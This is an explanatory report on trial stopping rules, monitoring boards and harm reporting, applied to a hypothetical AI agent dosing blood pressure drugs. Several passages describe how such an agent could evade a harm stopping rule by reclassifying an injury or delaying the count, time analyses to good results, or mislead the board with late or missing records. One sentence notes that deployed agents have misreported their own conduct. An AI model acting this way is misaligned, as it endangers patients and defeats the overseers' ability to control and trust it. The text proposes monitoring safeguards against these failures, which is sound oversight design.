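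*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) uses a simulated trial of two equally good treatments to show how stopping early can produce a false positive. At 143 people per group, treatment had succeeded for 45 people in one group and 29 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. An investigator who stopped then would have announced a benefit that did not exist. By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 people, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

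Testing only once does not solve the problem if the investigator watches the results and then chooses when to test. An investigator who stops at 143 participants because the difference between groups looks good would have stopped at 90 or 200 if it had looked good then, so there were many chances to mistake a random difference for a real effect.

### Boundaries for five looks

In a group-sequential design, statisticians plan a fixed number of looks at the data and require stronger evidence at each look than a single test at the end would need, so that the total risk of a false positive stays at 5%. They measure the evidence with z, the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). A single test at the end needs a z of 1.96.

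The two best-known sets of boundaries date from the 1970s. Pocock's uses the same critical z-value at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and falls, because early results are unstable. With five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k).

The blood pressure trial could have looks when 80, 160, 240, 320 and 400 people have finished their 12 weeks. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the agent's group and the usual-dosing group would have to differ by these amounts before the trial could stop for benefit:

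| People who have finished | Pocock z | Difference needed | O'Brien–Fleming z | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.41 | 8.1 points | 4.56 | 15.3 points |
| 160 | 2.41 | 5.7 points | 3.23 | 7.7 points |
| 240 | 2.41 | 4.7 points | 2.63 | 5.1 points |
| 320 | 2.41 | 4.0 points | 2.28 | 3.8 points |
| 400 | 2.41 | 3.6 points | 2.04 | 3.1 points |

Pocock's boundaries make it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the end. If the trial finished with a difference of 3.3 points, it would succeed under O'Brien–Fleming but fail under Pocock. Pocock's boundaries also require more participants. In a bone marrow cancer trial reanalysed in *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a Pocock-type rule required 838 patients and an O'Brien–Fleming rule required 702. O'Brien–Fleming requires only slightly more participants than a single test. A kidney trial with three planned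 analyses needed 560 people instead of 546, according to *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy in the intensive*.

O'Brien–Fleming suits the blood pressure trial better. No change in dosing is likely to lower blood pressure by 15 points more than usual care, so the rule effectively prevents stopping for benefit at the first look, when only 40 people in each group have finished. Early stopping would also spare fewer people than the table implies. If eight people join each week, 176 will have joined by the time the 80th finishes, and all 400 will have joined before the fourth look.

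Looks rarely happen exactly on schedule, so in 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% risk the statisticians may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. A function that imitates O'Brien–Fleming uses almost nothing by the first of five looks, 0.08% by the second, 0.8% by the third, 2.4% by the fourth and the full 5% by the end. If the second look came after 180 people instead of 160, the statisticians would recalculate the boundary for that point. They must not move a look because the results seem promising.

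A Brazilian trial of surgery to remove clots after a stroke used a spending function with interim analyses at 25%, 50% and 75% of the planned participants. Ciolino and colleagues report that the trial crossed its stopping boundary at the first analysis, when 174 of the planned 690 people had been followed for 90 days. By then 221 people had joined, so the trial didn't need to enroll the other 469, and hospitals got the answer sooner.

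### Stopping for futility

A trial can also stop because it is unlikely to succeed. Statisticians estimate its conditional power, the chance of a significant result at the end given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining participants. They often consider stopping when conditional power falls below 10 or 20%.

Suppose after 240 people the agent's group is ahead by only half a point. If the remaining 160 people show the same difference, the chance of crossing the final boundary is about 0.3%. If they show the four-point difference the sponsor had hoped for, the chance is about 11%. Even under the optimistic assumption, there is little reason to continue for the sake of the main outcome.

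The SHINE trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke stopped for futility at its fourth interim look, with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 people enrolled. About 21% of patients had a good outcome on intensive control and 22% on standard control. A futility rule does not raise the risk of a false positive, but it can end a trial that would have succeeded, and it leaves less data on harms. SHINE's rule was therefore non-binding, meaning the people in charge could continue the trial for other good reasons.

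### An AI system that looks continuously

An AI agent that analyses a trial could test the results after every participant at almost no cost. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) reports simulations in which testing the results 20 times without correction raised the risk of a false positive from the intended 2.5% to about 15%. With no limit on the number of such tests, a false positive eventually becomes certain.

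Spending functions can allow for many interim looks, but only if the sponsor fixes the maximum size of the trial and nobody times a look according to the results. An agent with continuous access to the data could easily break both conditions, for example by checking again after a run of good results or recruiting another 50 people when the trial narrowly misses its boundary. A trial with such an agent needs a test that stays valid no matter when someone stops the trial.

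E-values provide one. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the treatment has no advantage. It is easiest to understand as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the AI agent doses better than doctors do. Statisticians pair each person who finishes in the agent's group with one who finishes on usual dosing, and record whether each was a success, meaning controlled blood pressure and no fainting injury. The gambler stakes 30% of the current money on every pair:

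- If only the agent's participant succeeds, the money is multiplied by 1.3.
- If only the other participant succeeds, it is multiplied by 0.7.
- If both succeed or both fail, it stays the same.

After 10 wins and four losses, the gambler has 1.3¹⁰ × 0.7⁴ = $3.31. After 20 wins and five losses, the gambler has $31.94, and one more win raises that to $41.52.

If the treatments are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely and the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $40 is at most 1 in 40. If it were higher, gamblers who planned to quit at $40 would on average leave with more than the $1 they brought. The sponsor can therefore stop the trial for benefit when the money reaches $40, with at most a 2.5% risk of a false positive, the usual standard for a one-sided test. The threshold is the same whether the agent checks the data five times or 5,000.

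The idea dates back to the 1940s, when Abraham Wald devised a test that inspectors could apply after every item and manufacturers used it to check wartime production, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) proves that tests based on e-values are formally equivalent to methods statisticians already use in adaptive trials, and that the simplest version is Wald's test without a boundary for giving up.

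Being able to look at the results at any time makes a trial less likely to detect a real effect unless its maximum size is increased. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials of up to 400 people in which one treatment worked for 30% and the other for 45%. With five looks, e-values detected the difference in 69% of trials and an O'Brien–Fleming rule in 87%. With 20 looks, the figures were 72% and 86%. By a standard approximation, a trial that monitors e-values continuously needs a maximum size about a third larger than a trial with a single final test to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The blood pressure trial would need a maximum of about 535 people instead of 400, though it would often stop earlier. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries would add only about a dozen people.

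The size of the bet also matters. In the same simulations with 20 looks, a gambler who staked 10% each time detected the difference in only 12% of trials. In *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, Baas (2026) reduces the loss of power in small, early cancer trials by basing each bet on the money in hand and the number of patients left.

The blood pressure trial does not need continuous tests for benefit, since getting the answer a month later is unlikely to cause any deaths. It should use the five planned looks, and could also calculate an e-value as extra information. Stopping as soon as either method crossed its threshold would raise the risk of a false positive again.

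### Stopping for harm

A trial needs strong evidence to stop early for benefit, because doctors may rely on the result to treat thousands of people. It needs less evidence to stop for harm, because stopping unnecessarily loses time and knowledge, but missing a real harm leads to more injuries. Participants can be harmed even when people are confident in a treatment. In CAST, a trial of heart drugs meant to prevent sudden death, more people died on the drugs than on placebo.

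Some protocols require stronger evidence to stop a trial for benefit than for harm. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, a protocol for testing malaria and HIV drugs, sets the boundary for benefit at 4.33 at the first look and 2.96 at the second. The boundary for serious harm is about 2.37 at every look, since the trial does not aim to prove harm conclusively.

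For the blood pressure trial, the sponsor could set a rule that does not depend on the five looks at the data. The agent would stop dosing if there is more than a 90% chance that the true rate of fainting with injury under its dosing exceeds 5%. The calculation updates a beta distribution, as in Thompson sampling, by adding the number of patients who faint and are injured to the first parameter and the number of other patients to the second. It starts from Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5% and counts about as much as data from 20 earlier patients, one of whom fainted and was injured.

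After 40 people in the agent's group, four injuries give a Beta(5, 55) distribution for the true injury rate. There is an 83% chance that the rate is above 5%, so the agent continues. Five injuries give Beta(6, 54) and a 93% chance, so it stops. The same rule would stop the agent after four injuries among 20 people, nine among 100 or 15 among 200.

The starting assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the 90%. A sponsor who started with Beta(1, 99), as if one in 100 earlier patients had fainted, would calculate a chance of only 30% from the same five injuries among 40 people. The ethics committee should ask for the number of injuries that would stop the trial, because few of its members could spot this problem in the formula.

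The rule can also miss real harm when few people have taken part. If the agent's true rate were 10%, twice the limit, there would still be a 63% chance of four or fewer injuries among the first 40 people. The protocol should therefore also have rules for single events. A participant who is injured by fainting should return to usual dosing at once, and a death that the dosing might have caused should suspend the agent for everyone until doctors have investigated.

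### First doses in people

Waiting for several injuries before stopping a trial is defensible with a licensed drug whose effects doctors know well, but when a drug has never been given to a person, one bad reaction may be enough reason to stop. Investigators therefore use dose escalation, giving a low dose to a small group and a higher dose to the next group only if the first group tolerated it. In sentinel dosing, one person in each group receives the drug first, and staff wait to see how that person reacts before giving it to the others. Two disasters show why the length of the wait and the size of the dose both matter.

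#### TGN1412, London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that directly stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. The German company TeGenero developed it, and the contract research firm Parexel ran the first human trial in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, at ten-minute intervals.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes what happened after the infusions. Severe headaches began about an hour later, followed by back pain, vomiting, fever and falling blood pressure. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a massive release of the chemicals that cause inflammation. Within 12 to 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. The trial's blood samples had gone to an outside laboratory, and staff did not have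 the results when they were first treating the men. All six survived, two after long periods of intensive organ support.

The first man received the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so by the time the first man could have shown symptoms, staff had treated or were treating four others. If staff had waited two hours after the first infusion before starting the second, the other five men would probably have avoided harm.

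Nobody had broken the protocol. TeGenero had told the ethics committee that a cytokine reaction was possible but the risk was low. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the ten-minute intervals between doses. The ethics committee asked about the volunteers' pay, their screening for tuberculosis and the wording of the information sheet, but not about dosing eight people within two hours.

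From May 2006, the British regulator required extra expert advice before authorising first human trials of similar drugs. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that a government expert group made 22 recommendations, including giving the first dose of a high-risk drug to one person and waiting before dosing anyone else. The Royal Statistical Society wanted every protocol to justify the interval between participants. The European Medicines Agency published its first guideline on the risks of such trials in 2007.

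#### BIA 10-2474, Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. The French firm Biotrial tested it in healthy volunteers in Rennes. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that single doses of up to 100 mg caused no serious harm. Biotrial then gave other groups repeated daily doses, reaching 50 mg a day in January 2016.

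On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one man went to hospital with neurological symptoms. The next morning, staff gave the other five men on the drug their sixth dose. The first man died a week after going to hospital, and the trial recorded serious adverse events in all six. French government inspectors later criticised Biotrial for not checking on the first man's condition before dosing the others, and for not formally telling them what had happened to him.

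An expert committee found weaknesses in the choice of dose. Animal data had suggested that the drug would completely block the enzyme FAAH at 10 to 40 mg, according to the French medicines agency's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (ANSM, 2016). In the volunteers, 5 mg blocked almost all of it, and the effect lasted for days. A daily dose ten times as large could hardly increase the intended effect, but it made the drug more likely to act on other enzymes. The drug was also much less selective than its rivals. The experts thought it had probably built up gradually in the brain, which would explain why repeated doses were more dangerous than a larger single dose (Medical Xpress, 2016).

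*Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports earlier warning signs in animals, which died at high doses and showed weakness and poor coordination even below toxic doses. Yet the committee concluded that the animal results met the requirements for starting human trials, and Bial pointed out that the committee's report had "identified no failure to comply with current rules and guidelines". American and European regulators later found that the harm was specific to this molecule, since hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without similar injuries.

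In Rennes, a rule that stopped all dosing when the first man fell seriously ill could have protected the other five, and a lower maximum dose might have protected all six. A two-hour wait would have made no difference because the harm took days to appear.

#### The rules since 2018

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early* (2017) took effect in February 2018. Its main requirements include:

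- One person receives the active drug first, and staff wait for a period that depends on how the drug behaves and how much they know about it.
- The next group starts only after a review of the data from all earlier groups, including harms that appeared late.
- The protocol sets a maximum exposure, taking into account the dose at which the drug fully blocks its target.
- In healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or two severe ones in the same group.
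- Investigators and participants learn about serious reactions before the next planned dose.

The blood pressure drug is licensed, but an AI agent has not yet dosed real patients with it. The sponsor could adapt sentinel dosing by having the agent treat ten people for four weeks before it treats anyone else. If its dosing made 15% of people faint within that time, the sponsor would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one case. A 2% risk would probably go unnoticed, so the trial would still need the later rules.

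Any new version of the model needs the same staggered start, because a faulty update could send 200 people the wrong dose on the same morning. In the London trial, it took an hour to give a dangerous drug to only six men.

### Who may change a rule

Someone who has seen the results can choose a stopping rule that produces the outcome they want. The European guideline therefore always requires an approved amendment to shorten the review between dose groups, though investigators may extend the review if the protocol allows it.

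The same principle applies to other stopping rules. The trial doctor, acting alone, can already stop the agent. If the sponsor wants to relax a rule, people who have not seen the unblinded results should write the amendment for the ethics committee. The board that sees those results may still advise the sponsor to stop the trial before it reaches a boundary or continue past one, because a boundary reflects only part of the evidence, as Ciolino and colleagues stress. The board should record its reasons when it does this. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, investigators should explain their interim analyses and stopping guidelines, which lets readers compare the plan with what happened.

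Software can apply a rule without having the power to change it. Sokolova and Sokolov describe the statistician Donald Berry's proposal that a computer decide when to adapt a trial, using an algorithm fixed before the trial begins. They also want to separate calculating the evidence from the authority to stop the trial.

An AI agent whose goal is to finish the trial must not have that authority, because stopping would mean failing at its goal. It could avoid stopping without deleting the rule. After five injuries among 40 people, the chance that the true injury rate exceeds 5% is 93%, and the agent should stop the trial. Reclassifying one injury as ordinary dizziness would lower the calculated chance to 83%. Waiting until ten more people have finished without fainting would lower it to 87%, with five injuries among 50 people. Either choice could look like careful data handling, and both would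 let the agent continue the trial.

Doctors who do not know which group a participant is in should therefore decide what counts as a fainting injury. Simple software outside the agent's control should recalculate the chance after every injury and switch the agent off when the chance passes 90%. The agent may suspend its own dosing if it detects a problem, but only people may restart it. The agent also should not decide when to stop the trial for benefit, because an agent that its developers reward for successful trials would do best by stopping when the results looked favorable.

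### What early stopping costs

A trial that stops early for benefit tends to overestimate the benefit, because only a large observed difference can cross an early boundary. Suppose the agent really lowers blood pressure by four points more than usual dosing. Under O'Brien–Fleming, the trial can stop at the second look only if the observed difference is at least 7.7 points. The chance of this is about 6%, and the published result would then be at least 1.9 times the true benefit. Doctors might then accept a risk of fainting that a four-point benefit would not justify.

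Early stopping also leaves less evidence about harm. At the second look, only 80 people would have completed 12 weeks of dosing by the agent. Even if none of them had fainted and injured themselves, the true rate of such injuries could be nearly 4%.

These drawbacks are acceptable when the worse treatment kills. If the British ECMO trial had continued after the advantage was clear, more babies would have died, and a more precise estimate would not have justified those deaths. In the blood pressure trial, 12 more weeks of usual dosing would do most people little harm, and the main unanswered question is how often the agent makes people faint. Its sponsor should set the harm rule and a non-binding futility rule, and should not let the trial stop for benefit before the third look.

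## Data monitoring boards and the reporting of harm

A stopping rule works only if someone counts the injuries and compares the groups. Sponsors often give this job to the data monitoring board, usually the only body that sees each group's results separately while the trial is running. The ethics committee generally sees only combined figures.

The idea of a data monitoring board dates from 1967, when advisers to NIH recommended a formal committee to review results as they came in. They thought people who had designed and were running a trial could not be fully objective about its early results.

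FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how boards should work. The draft will replace guidance from 2006, but it was not yet final according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. Neither version is binding. FDA rules require a board only for emergency research without consent, but the draft strongly recommends one when participants risk serious harm such as a stroke or a hospital stay. It also warns that a board may be of little use in a short trial that recruits quickly. If all 400 people joined the blood pressure trial in the same week, most of it would be over before a board could act. If eight people joined each week, recruitment would take almost a year, giving a board time to act.

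### Members, charter and reports

The sponsor usually appoints and pays the board's members, which is an obvious weakness. The FDA tries to limit it by advising that members have no other financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. People with strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too. For the blood pressure trial, that would exclude both the agent's inventor and a doctor who has campaigned against AI dosing. But the FDA also warns against defining independence so strictly that nobody who knows the field can serve.

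Most board members are doctors in the relevant specialty, and at least one should be a statistician. Unusually risky trials may need an ethicist. Under the draft, sponsors should also consider including an expert in informatics and technology, and the blood pressure trial clearly needs one.

The board works under a written charter that sets out its questions, its meetings, the data it will see and the recommendations it can make. All members should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before anyone joins the trial. The charter should also state that the board may not redesign the trial after seeing unblinded results.

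The board's reports normally come in two parts. The open report covers recruitment, dropouts and late data for the whole trial, and the sponsor can read it. The closed report compares the groups. A statistician who has no part in running the trial prepares it, and only that statistician and the board discuss it. The FDA treats any comparison of the groups as unblinded, so the closed report is not safe to share even if it labels the groups A and B.

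After most meetings, the board recommends that the trial continue. It can also recommend a lower dose, stricter entry criteria, a new warning in the consent form, a pause, or an end to the trial. The sponsor decides whether to accept a recommendation to stop.

### What the board saw in CAST

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were about four times as likely to die as other survivors. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors believed the drugs would also save lives. CAST, a trial funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, aimed to test this belief in 4,400 people.

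*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes what the trial's monitoring board expected and saw. The investigators had planned a statistical test for benefit only. In March 1987, three months before enrolment began, the board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm. The board did not expect to need this boundary, and called it advisory because members did not want a formula to bind them.

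To keep its members objective, the board also chose to read coded tables that hid which group was taking the placebo. In September 1988 the tables showed three sudden deaths among 576 people on "Drug X", the placebo, and 19 among 571 on "Drug Y", the real treatment. If the drugs and the placebo were equally safe, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 trials. But the deaths recorded so far were only about 5% of the total expected, so the board left the codes sealed and planned to meet again in six months.

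In January 1989 the trial's coordinating centre warned the institute that the gap had grown. The board learned which group was which on 2 March, and asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. In April it confirmed the results and recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The two drugs had caused about one extra death for every 22 people who took them over an average of ten months, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989).

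| Date and outcome | Active drugs | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988, sudden deaths in the database (all three drugs) | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 |
| September 1988, after a later search for missing reports | 22 | 10 |
| April 1989, arrhythmia deaths and cardiac arrests (encainide and flecainide) | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 |
| April 1989, deaths from any cause (encainide and flecainide) | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 |

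The September figures would have crossed the advisory boundary, but ten events, seven of them on placebo, had not yet reached the database. The full count of 22 to 10 would not have crossed the boundary, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. If the board had stopped the trial in September, the evidence for stopping would have weakened within weeks, and doctors might have continued to prescribe the drugs. The board's mistake was to keep the codes sealed. If members had known that most of the deaths were on the active drugs, they could have ordered the search of the clinics in September instead of March.

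The board let the moricizine part continue, with a change. Previously, everyone had taken an active drug for a short period before randomisation, so nobody could tell whether the first doses were dangerous. Now the investigators randomly assigned people to moricizine or placebo for those first two weeks as well. By April 1991, 12 people on moricizine and three on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks. The results had still not crossed the boundary, and the board let the trial continue for three months. By July the count was 15 to three, the main comparison had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit, and the board recommended stopping.

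The blood pressure trial could make the same mistake with the first ten people the agent treats. The sponsor should also follow ten people on usual dosing over the same four weeks, although groups this small would reveal only a large danger. In CAST, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats as hoped, but more people died. An agent could likewise lower blood pressure, the trial's main outcome, and injure more people, so the board needs to see both results together.

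### From a fall to a report

Suppose a 71-year-old man in the agent's group gets up on a Saturday night, faints and breaks his hip. His wife calls the number on his trial card. The nurse who answers tells the trial doctor, who returns him to usual dosing. FDA drug rules also require the doctor to report the serious adverse event to the sponsor immediately.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* sets the next deadlines for drug trials that need the FDA's permission. An event is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other events can count as serious if the participant needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. Either the investigator or the sponsor can classify an event as serious, so neither can downgrade it alone.

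The broken hip is serious, but it would probably not trigger a rapid report to the FDA. Those reports are mainly for reactions that are both serious and unexpected, and the trial documents already name fainting with injury as the main danger. Nobody could tell from this one case whether the dose caused the faint, since 71-year-olds also faint for other reasons. The sponsor would have to report a clinically important rise in such injuries, or a higher rate in the agent's group than in the other. Only someone who compares the groups can see that difference, so the board is the main protection against the most likely harm in this trial.

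Other events have firm deadlines. The agent probably counts as a device under test, so the table also includes device deadlines from *Reports* in the Code of Federal Regulations and from FindLaw, which reproduces the sponsor's duties.

| Event | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious adverse event in a drug trial | The investigator tells the sponsor | Immediately |
| An unexpected death or life-threatening event that the drug may have caused | The sponsor tells the FDA | 7 calendar days after first hearing of it |
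| Another serious, unexpected event that the drug may have caused, or a clinically important rise in a known one | The sponsor tells the FDA and all investigators | 15 calendar days after deciding that it qualifies |
| An unanticipated harmful effect of the agent | The investigator tells the sponsor and the ethics committee | 10 working days |
| An unanticipated effect that poses an unreasonable risk | The sponsor ends the affected part of the trial | 5 working days after deciding this, and no more than 15 after first hearing of the effect |

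The ethics committee also receives the safety reports sent to the FDA, according to NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB*. WCG explains that the FDA considers the events in these reports unanticipated problems, which committees must be told about in any case.

These deadlines are long for an AI agent. If eight people join each week, the agent will be dosing about 48 people at any time. In 15 working days, or three weeks, it would make about 1,000 more decisions. The sponsor should suspend the agent before investigating.

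The FDA has also tried to reduce how often sponsors need to unblind results. In December 2025 it replaced its older safety reporting guidance, and Federal Register (2025) lists new approaches to combined analyses among the changes. One possible approach is to track the total number of cases across both groups. If 2% of people normally faint and hurt themselves, staff would expect eight cases among 400 participants. If the agent tripled the rate in its own group, there would be about 16. That increase should prompt an independent reviewer to compare the groups, but the total alone would not show that the agent was responsible.

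### Software that finds and classifies harm

An AI model can search messages and medical records for signs of harm. Medable's agent, for example, looks for a new medicine with no matching adverse event. A model can also code an event, turning "I blacked out in the shower" into a term from MedDRA, the standard dictionary for such reports, and draft an opinion on whether the treatment caused the event.

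Published data on how often AI gets these steps wrong in live trials are scarce. A vendor's average accuracy would not be enough, because it doesn't show how often the software misses a fainting injury. The stopping rule halts the agent after five injuries among 40 people. If the software catches 95% of injuries, the chance that it catches all five is 77%, so in almost a quarter of such cases the agent would carry on after it should have stopped.

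The sponsor can measure the miss rate before the trial by giving the software invented messages that describe fainting in everyday language, such as "woke up on the bathroom floor". If the software finds all of 60 such messages, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5%. It would have to find all of 300 to show that the rate is below about 1%.

Coding errors can hide a pattern even when the software finds every event. If the software codes six similar injuries as "fall", "dizziness", "wrist fracture" and "loss of consciousness", no single term appears often enough to look unusual. Doctors should decide before the trial which terms to count together, and the doctors who classify fainting injuries should read the participant's own words as well as the assigned code.

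The dosing agent should not help judge what caused a harm, since it would be assessing its own decisions. A separate model could draft an opinion, but the doctor should write down their own view before reading it. Software may mark an event as more serious than staff thought, but only a doctor should mark it as less serious.

When an AI system reads participants' messages, it may be unclear when the reporting deadline starts. For a life-threatening reaction, the seven days run from when the sponsor first receives the information. If a participant describes the reaction to the app at 2 a.m. on Saturday and no person reads the message until Monday, the sponsor should count from 2 a.m. on Saturday, because otherwise it could gain time by leaving messages unread.

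### Results sent to the regulator in real time

The FDA announced on 28 April 2026 that AstraZeneca and Amgen had begun trials that would report to the agency in real time. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is an earlier-stage trial in small cell lung cancer, for which the company was still choosing final sites. The FDA had already received and validated signals from the AstraZeneca trial through Paradigm Health (2026), which calls itself the initiative's sole technology provider.

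The FDA agreed with each company in advance which signals it would receive. *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, who gave the examples of a fever, a hospital admission and a shrinking tumour. Normally, staff copy such information into a trial database and send it to the sponsor, who combines it and later submits it to the FDA. In the new system, a hospital can transmit data as soon as someone enters it in the original record, according to Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* (Schell).

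Schell reports that critics worry the new system could create pressure to react to immature signals. Sarah Moeller, a consultant on regulatory inspections, wrote on LinkedIn that the initiative does not ensure that the data are sound, that participants gave proper consent or that a monitoring board has reviewed the results. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, gave critics some reason to worry when he asked, "Can we make a decision based on less information?"

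CAST supports both sides. With faster reporting, the ten missing events might have reached the board in September 1988, and the board could have judged the drugs on complete figures. But a regulator watching the live database would have seen 19 deaths against three, a much larger difference than the true one. Real-time reporting should help most if it brings in missing events quickly and the board still decides what they mean. In a randomised trial, the FDA should normally let the board see any comparison of the groups first. If regulators react before the board does, the sponsor may guess which group is doing better.

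The FDA also proposed a wider pilot of AI in early-phase trials, including its use in monitoring safety and choosing doses. The FDA extended the deadline for comments to 29 June (Federal Register, 2026), and almost 240 organisations and individuals responded (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*). BIO, a biotechnology trade group, asked whether the FDA would see raw health records or checked data, and whether an AI recommendation about dosing would require a protocol amendment. It urged the FDA to use predefined signals rather than patient-level data. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, wanted people to review the output of the FDA's own AI before it influenced a decision. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy thought three to six months was too short for the pilot, and pointed out that not every decision benefits from speed.

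The FDA had planned to choose participants in August, but it is unclear whether it did. Makary and Walsh both left soon after the April announcement. On 3 November, Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that nobody had yet shown that real-time reporting would meaningfully shorten drug development. The government is still moving in this direction. Jensen (2026) reports in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials as Chinese competition* that on 30 September HHS launched Surpass, a five-year programme that would turn separate trials into "a continuous learning system". If trials have no clear breaks between phases, boards will lose a natural point to stop and review the evidence.

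### When the AI keeps the records

The FDA's advice on independence concerns the board, the statistician and the sponsor. It offers little protection if the data are wrong before they reach the statistician. If the blood pressure agent chooses the doses, reads the messages and writes to the trial database, an honest and expert board could approve a dangerous trial because the report it receives shows no injuries.

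AI agents already in use have sometimes given false accounts of their own conduct, as OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. An agent could also mislead a board without lying, by entering injuries late, as happened by accident in CAST, or by leaving out a message it misunderstood. An agent that keeps records for both groups would also see the comparison that the trial hides from everyone except the board and its statistician.

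The board therefore needs data that do not pass through the agent. Blood pressure monitors can send readings directly to a database that the agent can read but not change. Hospitals can report admissions to trial staff, if participants agree. Staff should also call every participant at four, eight and 12 weeks and ask about falls, fainting and any message that went unanswered. At ten minutes each, the 1,200 calls would take 200 hours, or a little over three hours a week for the whole trial. Staff must call both groups equally often, or they would find more injuries in the group they called more.

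Comparing these sources can also help estimate how many injuries both missed. Suppose the agent records eight fainting injuries in its group and staff find ten through their calls, with six in both sets. The agent has recorded 60% of the injuries that staff found. If it has recorded the same share of all injuries, there have been about 13, one more than the two sources found together. The true number could be higher, because someone who hides a fall from the app may also hide it from a nurse.

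Software outside the agent's control should log each action as it happens, in a store run by someone other than the vendor. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous one, so that later changes or deletions can be detected. The log can show that the agent received a report of fainting and ignored it, but not that a participant fell if nobody reported the fall.

A second AI model could read these logs and raise an alarm much sooner than a monthly meeting. It should not count as independent if it comes from the same maker as the agent, because the two models may share training data and therefore miss the same problems. A board member with the same ties to the product would have to stand down. If each model misses 10% of dangerous decisions, both will miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they make the same mistakes. A model from another company is a better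 choice, though *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found related errors across different companies' models. A nurse's phone call is more likely to catch what both models miss, because it does not depend on the same data.

### Extra charter clauses for the blood pressure trial

The sponsor could add these clauses to a standard charter:

1. One member is a specialist in AI systems. No member has worked for, or owns shares in, the sponsor, the vendor or the company that makes the underlying model.
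2. The board's statistician receives hospital reports, notes of staff calls and blood pressure readings directly. The agent cannot change these records or see results for the usual-dosing group.
3. The board meets before anyone joins, after the agent has treated the first ten people for four weeks, and every month from then on. It also meets within 24 hours of a death or an automatic stop.
4. Each closed report gives the number of fainting injuries by group and by source, the delay before each one reached the database, and every injury that the agent received a report of but did not record.
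5. The board's chair can halt the agent alone at any hour, as the trial doctor and the named deputy already can. The limiting software must block all new doses within five minutes.
6. After a halt, staff cancel any schedule stored on participants' phones and contact everyone in the agent's group before their next dose. A doctor first reviews those whose dose went up in the past 14 days.
7. The trial doctor may restart the agent after a technical fault that affected nobody's dose. After any other halt, restarting requires the board's written advice and the ethics committee's approval.
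8. If the board recommends ending the agent's dosing, the agent stays off while the sponsor decides. A sponsor that rejects the recommendation must send its reasons to the ethics committee and the FDA.

The fifth clause gives the chair a power that boards do not normally have. This power is reasonable here because halting the agent does not end the trial, and participants continue on usual dosing. A mistaken halt would lose some data, while a delay could lead to another broken hip. Investigators would also infer from a halt that something looked wrong, which could influence how they treat participants afterwards, so the chair should not reveal any figures.

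Monthly meetings are necessary because the first planned look at the main outcome comes after 80 people have finished, about five months into the trial. By then the agent will have made more than 5,000 dosing decisions.

Staff should rehearse a halt with invented participants before the trial and every month during it, including once at night. They should time how long the software takes to block new doses and how long it takes to reach everyone. If either time exceeds its limit in a rehearsal before the trial, the agent should not start dosing real people.

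## Past oversight failures and how to check for them

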